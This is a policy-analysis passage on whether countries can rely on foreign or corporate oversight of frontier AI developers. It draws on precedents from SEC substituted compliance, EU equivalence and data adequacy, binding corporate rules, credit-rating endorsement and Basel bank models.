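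OpenAI's idea reappeared in an Illinois liability bill. SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would have protected developers from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did at least $1 billion of damage. To qualify, a developer must not have caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly, and must have published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer with a substantially similar protocol could satisfy the conditions by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety requirements under Article 56 of the AI Act, which provides for codes of practice. Alternatively, it could enter an agreement that gave a federal agency access to its models for evaluation and allowed the government to release information about models already on the market.

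Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI backed the bill and that Anthropic opposed it, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Recognition would have affected liability as well as paperwork. People harmed by a model in Illinois could have lost their claim because the developer had made a promise to European regulators, even if those regulators never checked it. The Illinois General Assembly's record shows no action on the bill between 18 February and early April. The law that Illinois adopted in July, SB 315, recognizes only federal standards.

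### Foreign developers under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is established. As CIO Dive points out, the EU cannot dictate how American companies run their models in general, but those companies have to meet its standards to operate in Europe.

Article 54 of the EU AI Act requires a developer based outside the Union to appoint a representative inside it, by written mandate, before placing a model on the market. The representative checks that the developer has prepared the required technical documentation and keeps a copy for ten years. It must also cooperate with the AI Office and give it information on request. If it believes that the developer is breaking the Act, it must end the mandate and tell the AI Office. Developers of some open-source models are exempt, unless the model poses what the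 Act calls systemic risk. European officials therefore have a representative inside the Union to deal with, but most of the people and records they might need remain abroad, in cities such as San Francisco or Hangzhou.

According to PPC Land, a trade publication, the Code of Practice was finished on 10 July 2025 and covers transparency, copyright and safety. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did, must find another way to show that it complies with the Act. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

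None of the Act's provisions on these duties lets the Commission declare another country's rules equivalent, though it can do so in finance and, by a similar procedure, in data protection. Even if Congress copied the Code of Practice word for word and enforced it well, American developers would still owe every duty directly to the EU. One likely reason for the omission is that EU lawmakers settled the Act's text in 2023, when no other country had comparable rules to recognise.

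The Act does allow foreign inspectors for some other products. An independent organisation known as a notified body may have to check some high-risk AI systems, such as certain facial-recognition systems, before they are sold. Article 39 allows organisations from countries that have an agreement with the EU to do this work, if they meet the Act's requirements for notified bodies or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. A Canadian laboratory could therefore check a facial-recognition system for the European market if an agreement covered that work.

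However, the laboratory would apply EU law, so the EU would be accepting Canada's inspectors but not Canada's AI rules. Article 39 also doesn't cover general-purpose models such as Claude, because the Act doesn't require a notified body to approve them. Their developers assess and document the risks themselves, under the AI Office's supervision.

Even where governments don't recognize each other's oversight, developers can reduce duplication by writing one document for several regulators, as OpenAI did with its *Frontier Governance Framework*. This saves the company some drafting but doesn't reduce the regulators' supervisory work, because each still assesses the document under its own law and can reach its own conclusion.

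### South Korea, Japan and the United Kingdom

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, contains no procedure for treating compliance with American or European law as compliance with its own requirements. Its approach resembles the EU's. The Act applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users, and it requires foreign companies above certain thresholds to appoint a domestic representative. Companies whose systems exceed a training-compute threshold must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life.

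Under Korea's AI law, a company that offers "high-impact" AI, in areas such as health care, can satisfy some duties by taking comparable measures under other Korean statutes. As in the American states, this recognition covers only measures taken under the same country's laws.

Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 imposes little oversight that a foreign regime could replace. It asks companies to cooperate with government policy and lets the government investigate problems and offer guidance, but it sets no fines. The government must also issue guidelines in line with international norms. Japan has therefore taken much of the substance of its AI guidance from abroad without deciding whether any foreign supervisor is competent.

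The United Kingdom has no general AI statute. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models by agreement with the companies, and existing regulators cover particular uses such as medical devices and financial services. Frontier developers have no British safety duty like those in SB 53, so there is no such duty they could meet by obeying American law. Britain may rely heavily on the work of American developers and officials, but it has not formally found that work adequate.

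### Why recognition is easier inside a federation

California gives up very little by accepting a federal standard. Valid federal law already applies in California and overrides conflicting state law, and Californians elect members of Congress. California courts can also easily exercise jurisdiction over many of the leading developers. If the federal standard weakens, the office can revoke the designation without starting a trade dispute.

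A foreign host has none of these advantages. Also, under the World Trade Organization's agreement on services, a member that recognises one country's licences or certificates must give other members an adequate opportunity to show that theirs deserve the same treatment. If Rwanda formally accepted American approvals of AI services, China could probably ask it to consider Chinese approvals too.

States in the same federation do not necessarily accept each other's oversight. California, New York and Illinois have very similar AI laws, but none accepts compliance with another's. The stalled Illinois bill would have accepted another state's substantially similar framework, but the law that passed does not. Once all three laws are in force, a developer that loses control of a model may have to report the incident separately to each state. The states have agreed to recognise only federal law, which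 could override theirs anyway.

A foreign host could still write a similar provision. Rwanda, for example, could designate California's incident-reporting rules and make a developer's failure to follow them a violation of Rwandan law. Rwanda would then need access to the reports. California exempts them from its public records law, and SB 53 lets officials share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but doesn't mention foreign governments. New York's law allows sharing with "other governmental entities", which may include a foreign regulator, but the state decides whether to share. A more dependable solution would be to adapt New York's rule on federal reports and require the developer to send Rwanda a copy of each report it makes to California.

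## How have regulators decided that another country's oversight is good enough?

California has not yet had to decide whether a federal standard is "substantially equivalent" to its own. Financial regulators have made many such decisions, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has explained its own in unusual detail. The SEC regulates dealers in security-based swaps, which are contracts tied to the shares or debt of one or a few companies. A common type pays the buyer if a named company defaults. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created new rules for these dealers, including some foreign firms that already had a regulator at home.

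The SEC (2016) adopted Rule 3a71-6, which lets a foreign dealer meet certain American requirements by obeying comparable ones at home. The SEC (2021) applied this rule to the United Kingdom in an order of 30 July 2021. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of Britain's two main financial regulators, had asked for the order in March. The FCA did much of the work for the assessment, supplying its own comparison of the two countries' rules and information about how it supervised firms and enforced the law. It knew British law best, but it also wanted a favourable answer, so it mattered that the SEC published a proposed order and invited objections before deciding.

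### What the SEC examined

The SEC had to find that British rules produced outcomes comparable to those of its own. It judged this separately for different groups of requirements, such as risk control, capital, internal supervision and customer protection, so a country could pass on one and fail on another. One industry group wanted the SEC to accept a whole foreign regime once it found a significant part of it comparable. The SEC refused, because a good rule on one subject does not protect customers from a weak rule on another.

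Besides comparable rules, the SEC had to consider how effectively the foreign authority supervised firms and used its enforcement powers, which it called a critical part of any decision. Better Markets, a Washington group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, had asked it to examine specific factors, including the foreign regulator's funding, independence, staff expertise and enforcement record. The SEC replied that a list would not be practicable because the assessment would depend too much on the circumstances. This left it free to judge each case, but outsiders could not tell how weak enforcement would have to be before a country failed. Misjudging a supervisor can have serious consequences. In 2007 French authorities accepted the American supervisor of the insurer AIG as equivalent, less than two years before AIG needed a government rescue.

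The British order reduced this risk by covering only firms that British authorities watched closely, so the SEC did not have to judge how Britain supervised thousands of smaller firms. To use the order, a dealer had to be under the FCA's "fixed" supervision model, which was for firms that needed the most attention. If the Bank of England's supervisory arm also regulated the dealer, the dealer had to be in that regulator's top category. A country judging American oversight of AI could narrow its task in the same way, since only a handful of companies train the most capable models.

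Rule 3a71-6 also requires a memorandum of understanding with the home authority on supervision and enforcement. In the British memorandum, the FCA and the Bank of England agreed to keep the SEC informed about the dealers concerned and about proposed or final changes in British law that might materially affect them. If either side ended the memorandum, dealers could no longer use British rules to satisfy American duties that arose afterwards, which gives both sides a reason to keep sharing information.

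A regulator may need memoranda with more than one foreign authority. When the SEC (2021) issued a parallel order on France, it had already signed a memorandum with two French regulators, but dealers could not use the order until the SEC also had an arrangement with the European Central Bank, which supervised compliance with some of the same rules. American oversight of frontier AI is at least as scattered, with two state agencies involved in California alone. Rwanda's memorandum with Anthropic would not meet the SEC's condition, because it is with the developer rather than a regulator.

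Finally, the FCA had to give "adequate assurances" that no law or policy would prevent dealers from promptly showing the SEC their books and records or submitting to on-site inspection. The European Securities and Markets Authority, the EU's markets regulator, had objected that SEC inspections were invasive if not coordinated with the home regulator. The SEC still wanted the question settled in advance, with good reason, since IOSCO's 2015 survey had found that foreign law can block access to a firm's records.

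### What foreign rules could not replace

Some American requirements applied directly to foreign dealers no matter how good their home regime was. The most basic was registration. The SEC had concluded that without registration, it might lack information it needed, including what it learns from inspecting a dealer's books. Dealers also had to answer the SEC's requests for information, and British law could not replace American rules on reporting trades or keeping customers' assets separate.

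It also could not replace the American rules against fraud. The SEC said these rules were central to the integrity and reputation of American markets, and that applying two countries' rules at once caused fewer problems for fraud than for other matters. A dealer can easily obey two bans on lying to customers, though it might struggle to keep two different sets of records.

Most of these exclusions kept the SEC able to find out whether it had trusted a foreign regulator too much. An AI regulator could likewise keep the power to identify the developers active in its country, demand information from them and punish deception.

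Dealers also had limited freedom to choose between the two countries' rules. For firm-wide requirements, such as capital, a dealer had to use British rules for all its eligible business or none of it. For rules about individual transactions, it could follow British rules with British customers and American rules with American ones. Either way, it had to tell the SEC in writing which rules it was using and for what.

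If a dealer broke a British rule it was relying on, it also broke American law. This follows from the SEC's reply to Better Markets, which had argued that Congress never allowed the agency to exempt dealers from the new rules for obeying foreign ones. The SEC said it was exempting nobody, because the American duty still applied and obeying the British rule was another way to fulfil it. A dealer that did neither had breached that duty, and the SEC could act even if the FCA chose not to. One dealer's breach did not automatically end the arrangement for the others.

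This arrangement can make foreign rules binding under American law even where they have no American counterpart. Britain, unlike the United States, required dealers to have a procedure for reporting each month how many trades had gone unconfirmed for more than five business days. The securities industry's trade association, SIFMA, asked the SEC to drop this requirement from its conditions. The agency kept it, treating it as an inseparable part of how Britain made sure dealers put their trades in writing. A dealer that wanted credit for following the British rules on this subject therefore had to follow all of them, including the reporting requirement.

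### Oversight that stops at the border

In the 2016 rulemaking, the SEC expected to have difficulty accepting a foreign regime "if oversight is directed solely at the local activities" of its dealers. For example, if the FCA carefully checked how London dealers treated British pension funds but never looked at their sales to American ones, even an excellent enforcement record would offer little evidence that Americans were safe. The SEC gave the example of a home regulator that closely supervised a dealer's domestic office but paid less attention to its American branch. In that case, the SEC might accept home oversight only for the domestic office.

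The wording of a law can cause the same problem, as it did in the British order. British rules required dealers and certain types of counterparty to confirm the terms of their trades, but the legal definitions of those types left out firms organised outside the UK, including American ones. The SEC therefore required dealers to treat an American counterparty as if it met the British definitions. Because the law was complicated, the agency also checked its reading against guidance from the FCA and the EU's markets regulator. Many other British rules applied only to business that a dealer ran from an office in the UK, so the SEC limited the use of those rules to that business.

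For AI, the wording of the home country's law may be a smaller problem than what officials do, which is the subject of the SEC's warning. California's definition of catastrophic risk can include victims abroad, which could reassure a foreign lawyer. But a Rwandan regulator would want to know whether anyone in California had ever investigated a danger to people abroad, and whether American tests covered the ways Rwandans use Claude. Even very thorough national security tests by CAISI could leave a host country knowing little about whether a model gives safe medical advice in Kinyarwanda.

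### Two European methods

The European Union has two well-developed procedures for accepting foreign oversight, one for financial firms and one for personal data. The European Commission decides in both, but the procedures protect different interests.

In finance, the European Commission looks at whether a country's rules achieve the same outcomes as the EU's. Markets Media's *European Commission Sets Out Equivalence Policy* describes a finding of equivalence as a unilateral measure that lets EU authorities rely on the other country's rules and supervision. The Commission first holds a dialogue with the country's authorities and carries out a detailed assessment, with help where relevant from the EU's banking, insurance and securities markets supervisors. EU law provides for such findings in about 40 areas, according to CDE Almería's *Financial services commission sets out its equivalence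 policy with non-EU countries*, so a country can have a finding for one kind of business and none for another.

The Commission examines a country's rules in more detail and expects stronger safeguards when that country's firms have a large effect on EU markets, because they could do the EU more damage. Deslandes, Dias and Magnus (2019), in *Third country equivalence in EU banking and financial regulation*, noted that the Commission's policy required "stronger assurances" from these "high-impact" countries. The paper was written for the European Parliament while Britain, home to Europe's largest financial centre, was preparing to leave the EU. This approach to equivalence makes good use of scarce staff. Applied to AI, it would mean studying American and Chinese oversight closely and spending much less time on a country whose only developer had a few thousand foreign users.

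Equivalence findings also become outdated. The European Commission's *Equivalence in the area of financial services* (2019) acknowledges that the facts behind some decisions may no longer be correct, and that relying on an old finding may bring new risks into the EU's financial system. The Commission and the supervisory agencies therefore share the monitoring of countries found equivalent. Findings on AI would probably become outdated faster, because developers often rewrite their safety policies.

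The EU's data protection procedure is stricter about individuals' rights. Under Article 45 of the General Data Protection Regulation, companies can send personal data to a country without special permission if the European Commission has found that the country gives it "adequate" protection. The Commission must consider the country's laws, including those on government access to data, and whether an independent authority enforces the rules. It must also consider whether people whose data leaves the EU have rights they can enforce in that country, including in court. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, gives an opinion, and representatives of the member states vote. The Commission must review each finding at least every four years.

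In 2015, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that another country's data protection is "adequate" only if it is "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. The case arose from a complaint by Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, about Facebook's transfers of data to the United States. The court struck down the Commission's finding that US protection was adequate, and struck down a second such finding in 2020. A country can use different methods from the EU as long as they work in practice. This resembles the SEC's comparison of outcomes, but the court tied its test to fundamental rights. The Commission cannot lower the standard because a country is a valuable trading partner or because few Europeans' data goes there.

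The 2015 ruling also gave individuals a way to challenge a finding. If someone complains that a country's protection is inadequate, a national data protection authority must examine the complaint even if the Commission has approved the country. Only the Court of Justice can annul the finding, but the complaint can lead to a case before that court.

A country can sometimes fix shortcomings in its rules before the Commission decides. Japan adopted supplementary rules for data from the EU, which gave extra protection to details such as sexual orientation and trade union membership, and the Commission found its protection adequate in 2019. The SEC instead closed gaps in British law by imposing conditions on dealers. A large market like the EU can ask another government to change its rules, but Rwanda would probably have to impose conditions on the developer.

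| | SEC substituted compliance | EU equivalence in finance | EU data adequacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Comparable regulatory outcomes | Same outcomes as EU rules | Protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's |
| Who contributes | Home regulator or firms apply; public comments | Home authorities; EU supervisory agencies | European Data Protection Board; member states |
| Who can use the finding | Registered foreign firms that meet its conditions | Firms covered by the finding | Anyone sending personal data to the country |
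| Main safeguard afterwards | SEC can still inspect and punish | Monitoring by the Commission and agencies | Regular reviews and challenges in court |

For AI, the better model depends on the harm. The financial method suits dangers that could spread through an economy, because regulators focus on the countries and firms that could cause the most damage. The adequacy test is more useful for a family harmed by bad medical advice, because regulators check whether a person abroad could obtain a remedy. American law would currently do poorly on this point, given the obstacles to a Rwandan family's claim.

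### Comparing outcomes or comparing rules

All three methods leave room for rules that differ from the host's own. Critics of the SEC's approach thought this gave regulators too much discretion. When the agency proposed it in 2013, Better Markets wanted the SEC to drop the comparison of outcomes and require foreign rules to match US rules in substance and form, continue to match them, and be enforced equally well. It doubted that anyone could predict whether two different sets of rules would lead to comparable results. Another group said that judging outcomes would be far more subjective than carefully comparing each rule.

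The SEC agreed that comparing rules one by one would be simpler and would produce more objective criteria. But it feared that such a test might rule out substituted compliance, because even very similar systems have technical differences. It also thought that foreign dealers might leave the American market, reducing competition, if they had to run two compliance systems.

The rules on reporting disputes show how much the choice of method can matter. Dealers and their customers sometimes disagree about what a swap is worth, and therefore about how much collateral one must give the other. If the customer then defaults, the collateral may not cover the dealer's loss. American rules require a dealer to report a dispute of more than $20 million promptly once it has lasted three or five business days, depending on the customer. British rules required dealers to report, at least once a month, disputes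 of more than €15 million that had lasted at least 15 business days.

Suppose a London dealer and an American fund take ten business days to resolve a $50 million dispute. The SEC would hear about it within about a week under the American rule, but no regulator would receive a report under the British rule. A regulator comparing the two countries rule by rule would therefore reject the British requirement as too slow.

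The SEC acknowledged the delay but accepted the British requirement, concluding that the two sets of requirements, taken as a whole, promoted comparable outcomes. It added a condition that dealers send it the same reports they sent the FCA. This spared dealers from building another reporting system, but it did not cover disputes that British law did not require anyone to report. The SEC gave little explanation of why losing several weeks' warning was acceptable. On this requirement, Better Markets' concern about subjective judgements seems justified.

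The same method, however, led to a stricter decision on capital. The SEC's rule is meant to ensure that the assets a dealer can sell quickly are worth more than what it owes, excluding certain loans that rank behind its other debts. British dealers followed the international Basel standard, which was designed for banks and also counts assets that are harder to sell quickly, such as property and unsecured loans.

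A hypothetical dealer has $600 million in assets, of which $500 million is easy to sell, and $450 million in debts. Its capital, total assets minus debts, is $150 million. If its assets are worth $400 million after the Basel standard adjusts for their risk, its capital ratio is 37.5 per cent (150 ÷ 400), far above the basic Basel minimum of 8 per cent. But its easily sold assets exceed its debts by only $50 million, a thin cushion if all its creditors wanted their money at once.

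The SEC found that the two standards led to different outcomes, even after accounting for Britain's separate liquidity rules. It let dealers use the British capital rules only if their liquid assets exceeded their total debts by at least $100 million, and by at least $20 million after a deduction for risk. The imaginary dealer would fall $50 million short of the first requirement.

SIFMA objected that the condition replaced the British regulator's judgement with the SEC's and might make other countries less willing to defer to the SEC. Better Markets thought that if the SEC had to add conditions imitating its own rule, the British rules were not comparable and the agency should consider refusing to defer to them. Americans for Financial Reform's *Letter to the SEC on Conditional Substituted Compliance* (2021) supported holding foreign dealers to the SEC's capital standards, which it considered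 stricter than Basel's. Better Markets was right that the British capital rules did not qualify on their own, but the condition protected American customers against the specific weakness the SEC had found while letting dealers otherwise follow British rules.

The two decisions differ mainly in how precisely the SEC defined the outcome it wanted. For capital, it wanted dealers to hold more than a dollar in liquid assets for each dollar of debt, which the Basel standard did not guarantee. It might have accepted the British rules without a condition if it had asked only whether dealers could absorb large losses. For disputes, it was satisfied that the British rules reduced risk and that it would receive some reports, but it would have rejected those rules if it had insisted on hearing about disputes within a week.

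A country comparing AI laws would face the same choice, and would do better to define its outcomes before it looks at the foreign law. Suppose it wanted to ensure that officials heard about any loss of control over a model within 72 hours. New York's general deadline for reporting incidents would meet that standard, but California's 15-day deadline would not. If the country required only that officials hear about serious incidents in time to investigate them, it could accept both.

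## When have regulators accepted a company's own group-wide rules?

A host country that doubts American AI law might still want to rely on one developer's safety policy. Regulators have sometimes accepted a company's internal rules in this way. The closest precedent is in data protection. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company can send personal data to a country whose data protection the European Commission has not found adequate if the company provides suitable safeguards. For a corporate group, these safeguards can be binding corporate rules, a data protection policy that its member companies must follow when they send data to one another.

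### Binding corporate rules

Suppose a hotel group has its European headquarters in Paris and sends guests' records to its booking centre in India. The European Data Protection Board's *Recommendations 1/2022 on the Application for Approval* (2023) set out what the group must promise. The group's rules must spell out the GDPR's principles rather than merely refer to the GDPR. The group must make the rules legally binding on each company, most simply through a contract between the companies, and on employees, for example through employment contracts with penalties. It must also develop its staff training before approval.

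Guests can enforce most of these promises themselves. One group company in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) must normally accept liability for breaches by group members outside the area. If the Indian centre misused a guest's records, the guest could sue the Paris company as if that company had broken the rules in France. A guest living in Germany could sue in a German court. The guest would have to prove damage and show that a breach had probably caused it, and the Paris company would then have to prove that the Indian centre was not responsible. The Paris company must also confirm every year that it has enough assets, or has made other arrangements, to pay compensation.

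One national data protection authority leads the approval, and the EDPB gives an opinion on its draft decision. The group can then use the rules for transfers from all 30 countries without asking each country's authority for approval. A small authority, such as Malta's, can therefore rely on a better-staffed authority's review, after having had a chance to comment through the EDPB.

When European authorities approve a group's rules, they check that the promises are adequate, but not that each transfer is lawful. Before sending data, the group must assess whether Indian law would prevent the booking centre from keeping the promises. If it would, and extra safeguards cannot solve the problem, the group must suspend the transfers. A group may adopt the rules as its worldwide policy, but the approval covers only data leaving Europe. A Rwandan guest at the group's hotel in Kigali might benefit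 from the policy, but no European authority would have approved it for that guest's data.

The group must audit compliance at regular intervals that depend on the risk, and must guarantee the auditors' independence. European authorities can ask for the results and inspect any company covered by the rules, including the one in India. The rules may not limit inspections to business hours or let a company withhold information as a trade secret.

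Each year, the group must tell the authorities about any changes to its rules or confirm that there were none. It must report in advance any change that might weaken protection or significantly affect the rules, so that the authorities can decide whether the change needs a new approval. The authorities can also raise their standard after approving a group's rules. In 2023 the EDPB told groups that already had approval to bring their rules into line with its new recommendations in their 2024 updates. According to the EDPB's *Minutes 113th plenary meeting* (2026), it plans to expect the same of companies that handle data on behalf of others, once it has consulted on new recommendations for them.

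It is less clear how closely anyone watches a group after approval. The law firm McDermott Will & Emery warned clients in *Update Binding Corporate Rules Regulators Expand Requirements* that approval could take a long time, but said regulators generally trusted approved companies more and tended to examine their transfers less. That appeals to companies but is a risk for the hotel guest, because the authorities examined the company's promises much more closely than its conduct.

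### Credit ratings from abroad

A credit rating is an opinion about how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1060/2009 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009) generally lets banks, insurers and investment funds use ratings to meet EU requirements only if a rating agency established and registered in the EU issued them. Because some agencies have analysts around the world, the regulation also lets a registered EU agency endorse ratings that an affiliate produces elsewhere. If an agency's New York office rates an American company's bonds, for example, its Paris affiliate can endorse the rating. EU law then treats the rating as the Paris affiliate's own and holds that affiliate "fully responsible" for it.

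To endorse a rating, the Paris agency must be able to show the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), on a continuing basis, that the New York office meets standards at least as strict as the EU's. An American regulator must also supervise the New York office and have a cooperation arrangement with ESMA, and American law must prevent officials from interfering with the content of ratings.

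An agency must also have an objective reason for doing the work abroad, which makes it harder to keep only a nominal office in Europe. The agency has such a reason if the borrower is outside the EU. If an agency has just opened its European office and its specialists are still abroad, they can rate European borrowers for a time, but the agency must show that it is moving the work to the EU.

Regulators and the industry disagreed about whether the foreign country's rules had to be strict or whether a company's own rules could be enough. In May 2011, ESMA (2011) required the foreign country itself to have adopted rules as stringent as the EU's. ESMA's *Guidelines on the application of the endorsement regime under Article 4(3)* (2011) records that several respondents to its consultation argued that, because the EU rating agency was fully responsible for the ratings it endorsed, its foreign affiliate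 should be able to meet the standard through its own policies and procedures.

ESMA later moved towards this position, but under its *Guidelines on the application of the endorsement regime under Article 4(3)* (2019), it still assesses both the foreign country's legal and supervisory framework and the agency before endorsement can begin. An affiliate cannot prove that it meets the EU standard just by obeying foreign law. It must either follow the EU requirements directly or have internal rules at least as strict, and the EU agency must verify that it complies. Good company rules can therefore make up for some gaps in foreign law, but an affiliate with no supervisor at home could not use the arrangement.

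ESMA counts an internal rule as strict enough if it achieves the same objective and effects in practice as the EU requirement, and ESMA has published examples. To stop analysts growing too close to the companies they rate, EU law requires rating agencies to rotate them at set intervals. A foreign office can instead record how long each analyst has covered a company, change its teams gradually and keep strong rules on conflicts of interest. Where ESMA has listed no alternative, it recommends following the EU requirement. Agencies can therefore see in advance which differences ESMA will accept, whereas foreign swap dealers had to wait for the SEC's judgement on their country.

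The EU rating agency does most of the checking. ESMA suggests that it run automated checks, closely study a sample of ratings and review reports from the affiliate's compliance staff. The rating agency must also assess any important change to the affiliate's policies. If it finds a possible breach, it must tell ESMA and may have to stop endorsing new ratings or withdraw old ones. The law firm A&O Shearman noted that ESMA can also demand information from the rating agency about the affiliate's conduct.

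This puts one part of a company in charge of checking another, and the EU agency loses business if it finds that its affiliate has fallen short. The agency's legal responsibility is meant to outweigh that incentive. But ESMA excuses an agency that cannot show compliance for reasons outside its knowledge or control, which could reward an agency for not checking. To prevent this, the guidelines still require an excused agency to verify compliance.

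The regulation also lets smaller foreign agencies without an EU affiliate use an equivalence route, but only if the Commission has found their home country's rules equivalent, and several countries lost that status in 2019. The EU has found endorsement attractive enough to extend it to ratings of companies' environmental and social records. The trade publication ESG Post reported in *ESMA consults on new guidelines for non-EU ESG ratings endorsement* that ESMA was drafting similar guidelines for these ratings.

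### Banks' own models of risk

Banking regulators went further and let banks calculate some of their own legal requirements. A bank's capital ratio is its capital divided by its risk-weighted assets, in which riskier loans count for more. In the simpler method, regulators set the weights. Basel II, the international standard agreed in 2004, let a bank with its supervisor's approval use internal models to estimate how likely each borrower was to default and how much of the loan the bank would then lose.

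For example, if a bank lends $100 million to a company with a 1 per cent chance of defaulting within a year, and expects to lose 40 per cent of the loan in a default, its expected loss is $400,000 ($100 million × 0.01 × 0.4). A bank that puts the chance of default at 0.5 per cent expects to lose half as much. Basel II used these estimates in a formula for the loan's weight, so the more optimistic bank needed less capital for the same loan.

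A bank with subsidiaries in ten countries might have needed ten approvals for one model. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *High-level principles for the cross-border implementation of the New Accord* (2003) asked supervisors to avoid such duplication. The committee, which brings together banking supervisors from major economies, had long made the home supervisor responsible for overseeing a banking group as a whole. Under the principles, the home supervisor would also coordinate the approval of models and make the final decision on how the New Accord applied to the whole group.

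The committee thought a host could "rely entirely" on the home supervisor's approval work if the bank managed its risks centrally or used the same techniques throughout the group. If a subsidiary used different techniques, or ran one of the group's worldwide businesses, the host might be better placed to lead. Subsidiaries still had to obey the host's law. A host could refuse a model if its own law barred it from accepting the model, or if the home supervisor did not effectively supervise the whole group.

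The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) showed that banks could judge the same risks differently even with regulatory approval. The committee used supervisory data on more than 100 large banks and asked 32 international banks to assess the same hypothetical portfolios of loans to governments, banks and companies. Because every bank assessed the same borrowers, any difference had to come from the banks' methods or from what their supervisors allowed, rather than from some banks having safer customers.

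The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier but disagreed about how risky they were. For some outlier banks, this could move a capital ratio of 10 per cent up or down by as much as two percentage points. With $10 billion in capital, a ratio of 12 per cent implies risk-weighted assets of about $83 billion, and a ratio of 8 per cent implies $125 billion. At the extremes, one bank could calculate risk-weighted assets 50 per cent higher than another's for the same loans. Most banks fell within a narrower range, and in the larger set of supervisory data, most of the variation between banks' real loan books came from differences in what they held.

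Estimates varied least for loans to companies and most for loans to governments. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision suggested that this was partly because the kinds of borrowers it had chosen seldom default, which left banks with little data. Six months earlier, its *Regulatory consistency assessment programme (RCAP)* (2013) had included a similar exercise in which 15 banks assessed test portfolios of traded assets.

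In 2017 the committee limited how far banks could benefit from their own models. Under its revised standard, the last part of Basel III, a bank's total risk-weighted assets must be at least 72.5 per cent of the figure given by the regulators' simpler method. If that method gives $100 billion and the bank's models give $50 billion, the bank must use $72.5 billion. At the basic 8 per cent minimum, it then needs $5.8 billion in capital instead of $4 billion.

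The floor protects a host against the most optimistic models even if the home supervisor approved them too readily. But a bank whose loans really are as safe as its models estimate must still hold capital as if they were riskier. Each country also has to put the standard into its own law. In the United States, regulators' rules to implement the "Basel III Endgame" were still proposals in July 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

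### How a frontier developer's policy compares

In all three cases, regulators had legal powers over a company in their own territory, reviewed the arrangement before anyone could rely on it, and required continuing checks. The EU's rules for frontier developers provide some of the same protections, especially for companies that have signed the Code of Practice.

| Condition | Binding corporate rules | Endorsed credit ratings | Banks' internal models | Frontier developer in the EU |
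|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local entity that answers for the group | European member pays for breaches abroad | EU agency is fully responsible | Subsidiary must obey host law | Representative holds documents and cooperates |
| Approval beforehand | Lead authority, after the EDPB's opinion | ESMA assesses the country and the agency | Home supervisor, sometimes with hosts | None |
| Audit | Regular audits; authorities can inspect | EU agency checks its affiliate; ESMA can demand information | Supervisors reassess the models | Outside evaluation under the Code, with exceptions |
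| Notice of changes | Yearly, or in advance if protection might weaken | EU agency assesses changes and reports possible breaches to ESMA | Supervisors check that conditions for approval still hold | Code signatories send new versions to the AI Office |
| Common test | Same required promises for every group | EU requirements, with listed alternatives | Same hypothetical portfolios; later a floor | No shared capability threshold |

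The largest gap is liability. A developer's EU representative does not have to compensate people whom the model harms, and the representative may be an outside firm with no control over the developer. The Commission can fine the developer itself, but that does not compensate victims. If Rwanda copied the data protection model, a family harmed by wrong medical advice from Claude could sue a company in Kigali, which would then have to prove that Anthropic had kept its promises. Anthropic might not want to set up a well-funded subsidiary for one small market. Insurance or a bank guarantee could serve instead, since European authorities also accept other arrangements for paying compensation.

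Advance notice would have mattered in February 2026, when Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause. If rules like those for data transfers had applied, Anthropic would have had to tell regulators beforehand. They could have withdrawn their approval before the new policy took effect, though they could not have made Anthropic keep the old one. Under the Code's safety chapter, a signatory sends the AI Office a new version of its framework within five business days of confirming it, so officials may learn of a weakened commitment only after the company has adopted it. Requiring advance notice only of changes that might reduce protection would let developers make routine corrections without notifying regulators first, but regulators would need to check that companies were classifying their changes honestly.

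Audits of frontier developers have become more thorough, but even METR must accept Anthropic's redactions. Redaction is a reasonable way to keep dangerous information from the public, but a regulator can have a legal duty of confidentiality. For this reason, European data protection authorities do not accept trade secrecy as grounds for withholding audit results from them. A host country could likewise ask for the unredacted Risk Report, if it could keep the report secure.

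The Basel Committee's reasons for letting the home supervisor lead apply strongly to AI. A developer makes its main safety decisions at headquarters and usually offers much the same model everywhere, so it would be wasteful for 50 countries to each test whether the model helps people make biological weapons. But a host bank supervisor relied on approval work that the home supervisor had done, and neither California nor CAISI approves a developer's models. No American authority yet supervises a developer's safety work as a bank supervisor oversees a banking group, so by the committee's standard, a host country would have good grounds to refuse to rely fully on American oversight.

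Host countries could still use a common test without waiting for a home supervisor. They could send several developers the same evaluation results for an imaginary model and ask whether each company's policy would allow its release, and with what safeguards. Developers might agree on which models are more dangerous but disagree about when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger protection, much as the banks did. METR and Anthropic had this kind of disagreement over Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

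Such a test could show that one developer was much more lenient than the others, but not which developer was right. Banks' estimates varied most where defaults were rare, and there have been far fewer AI catastrophes than government defaults. A minimum standard would therefore be useful even if nobody knew whose risk estimates were best. For example, a group of host countries could agree on a short list of test results that would always require stronger safeguards, whatever the developer's policy allowed.

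## Where has reliance worked, and what monitoring did it take?

American and European inspectors check that medicine factories make drugs cleanly and consistently. Before 2017, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and a European authority sometimes inspected the same factory in the same year, even if it had a strong record. Under an agreement that took effect in November 2017, each side now uses the other's reports for most routine inspections, according to the FDA's *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2023).

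Poor inspections can cost lives. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives an example in *FDA Should Implement Strategies to Retain Its Inspection Workforce* (2024). Contaminated eye drops caused an outbreak of drug-resistant infections that blinded some patients and killed others. The FDA then inspected the manufacturer and found it had not followed procedures to prevent contamination.

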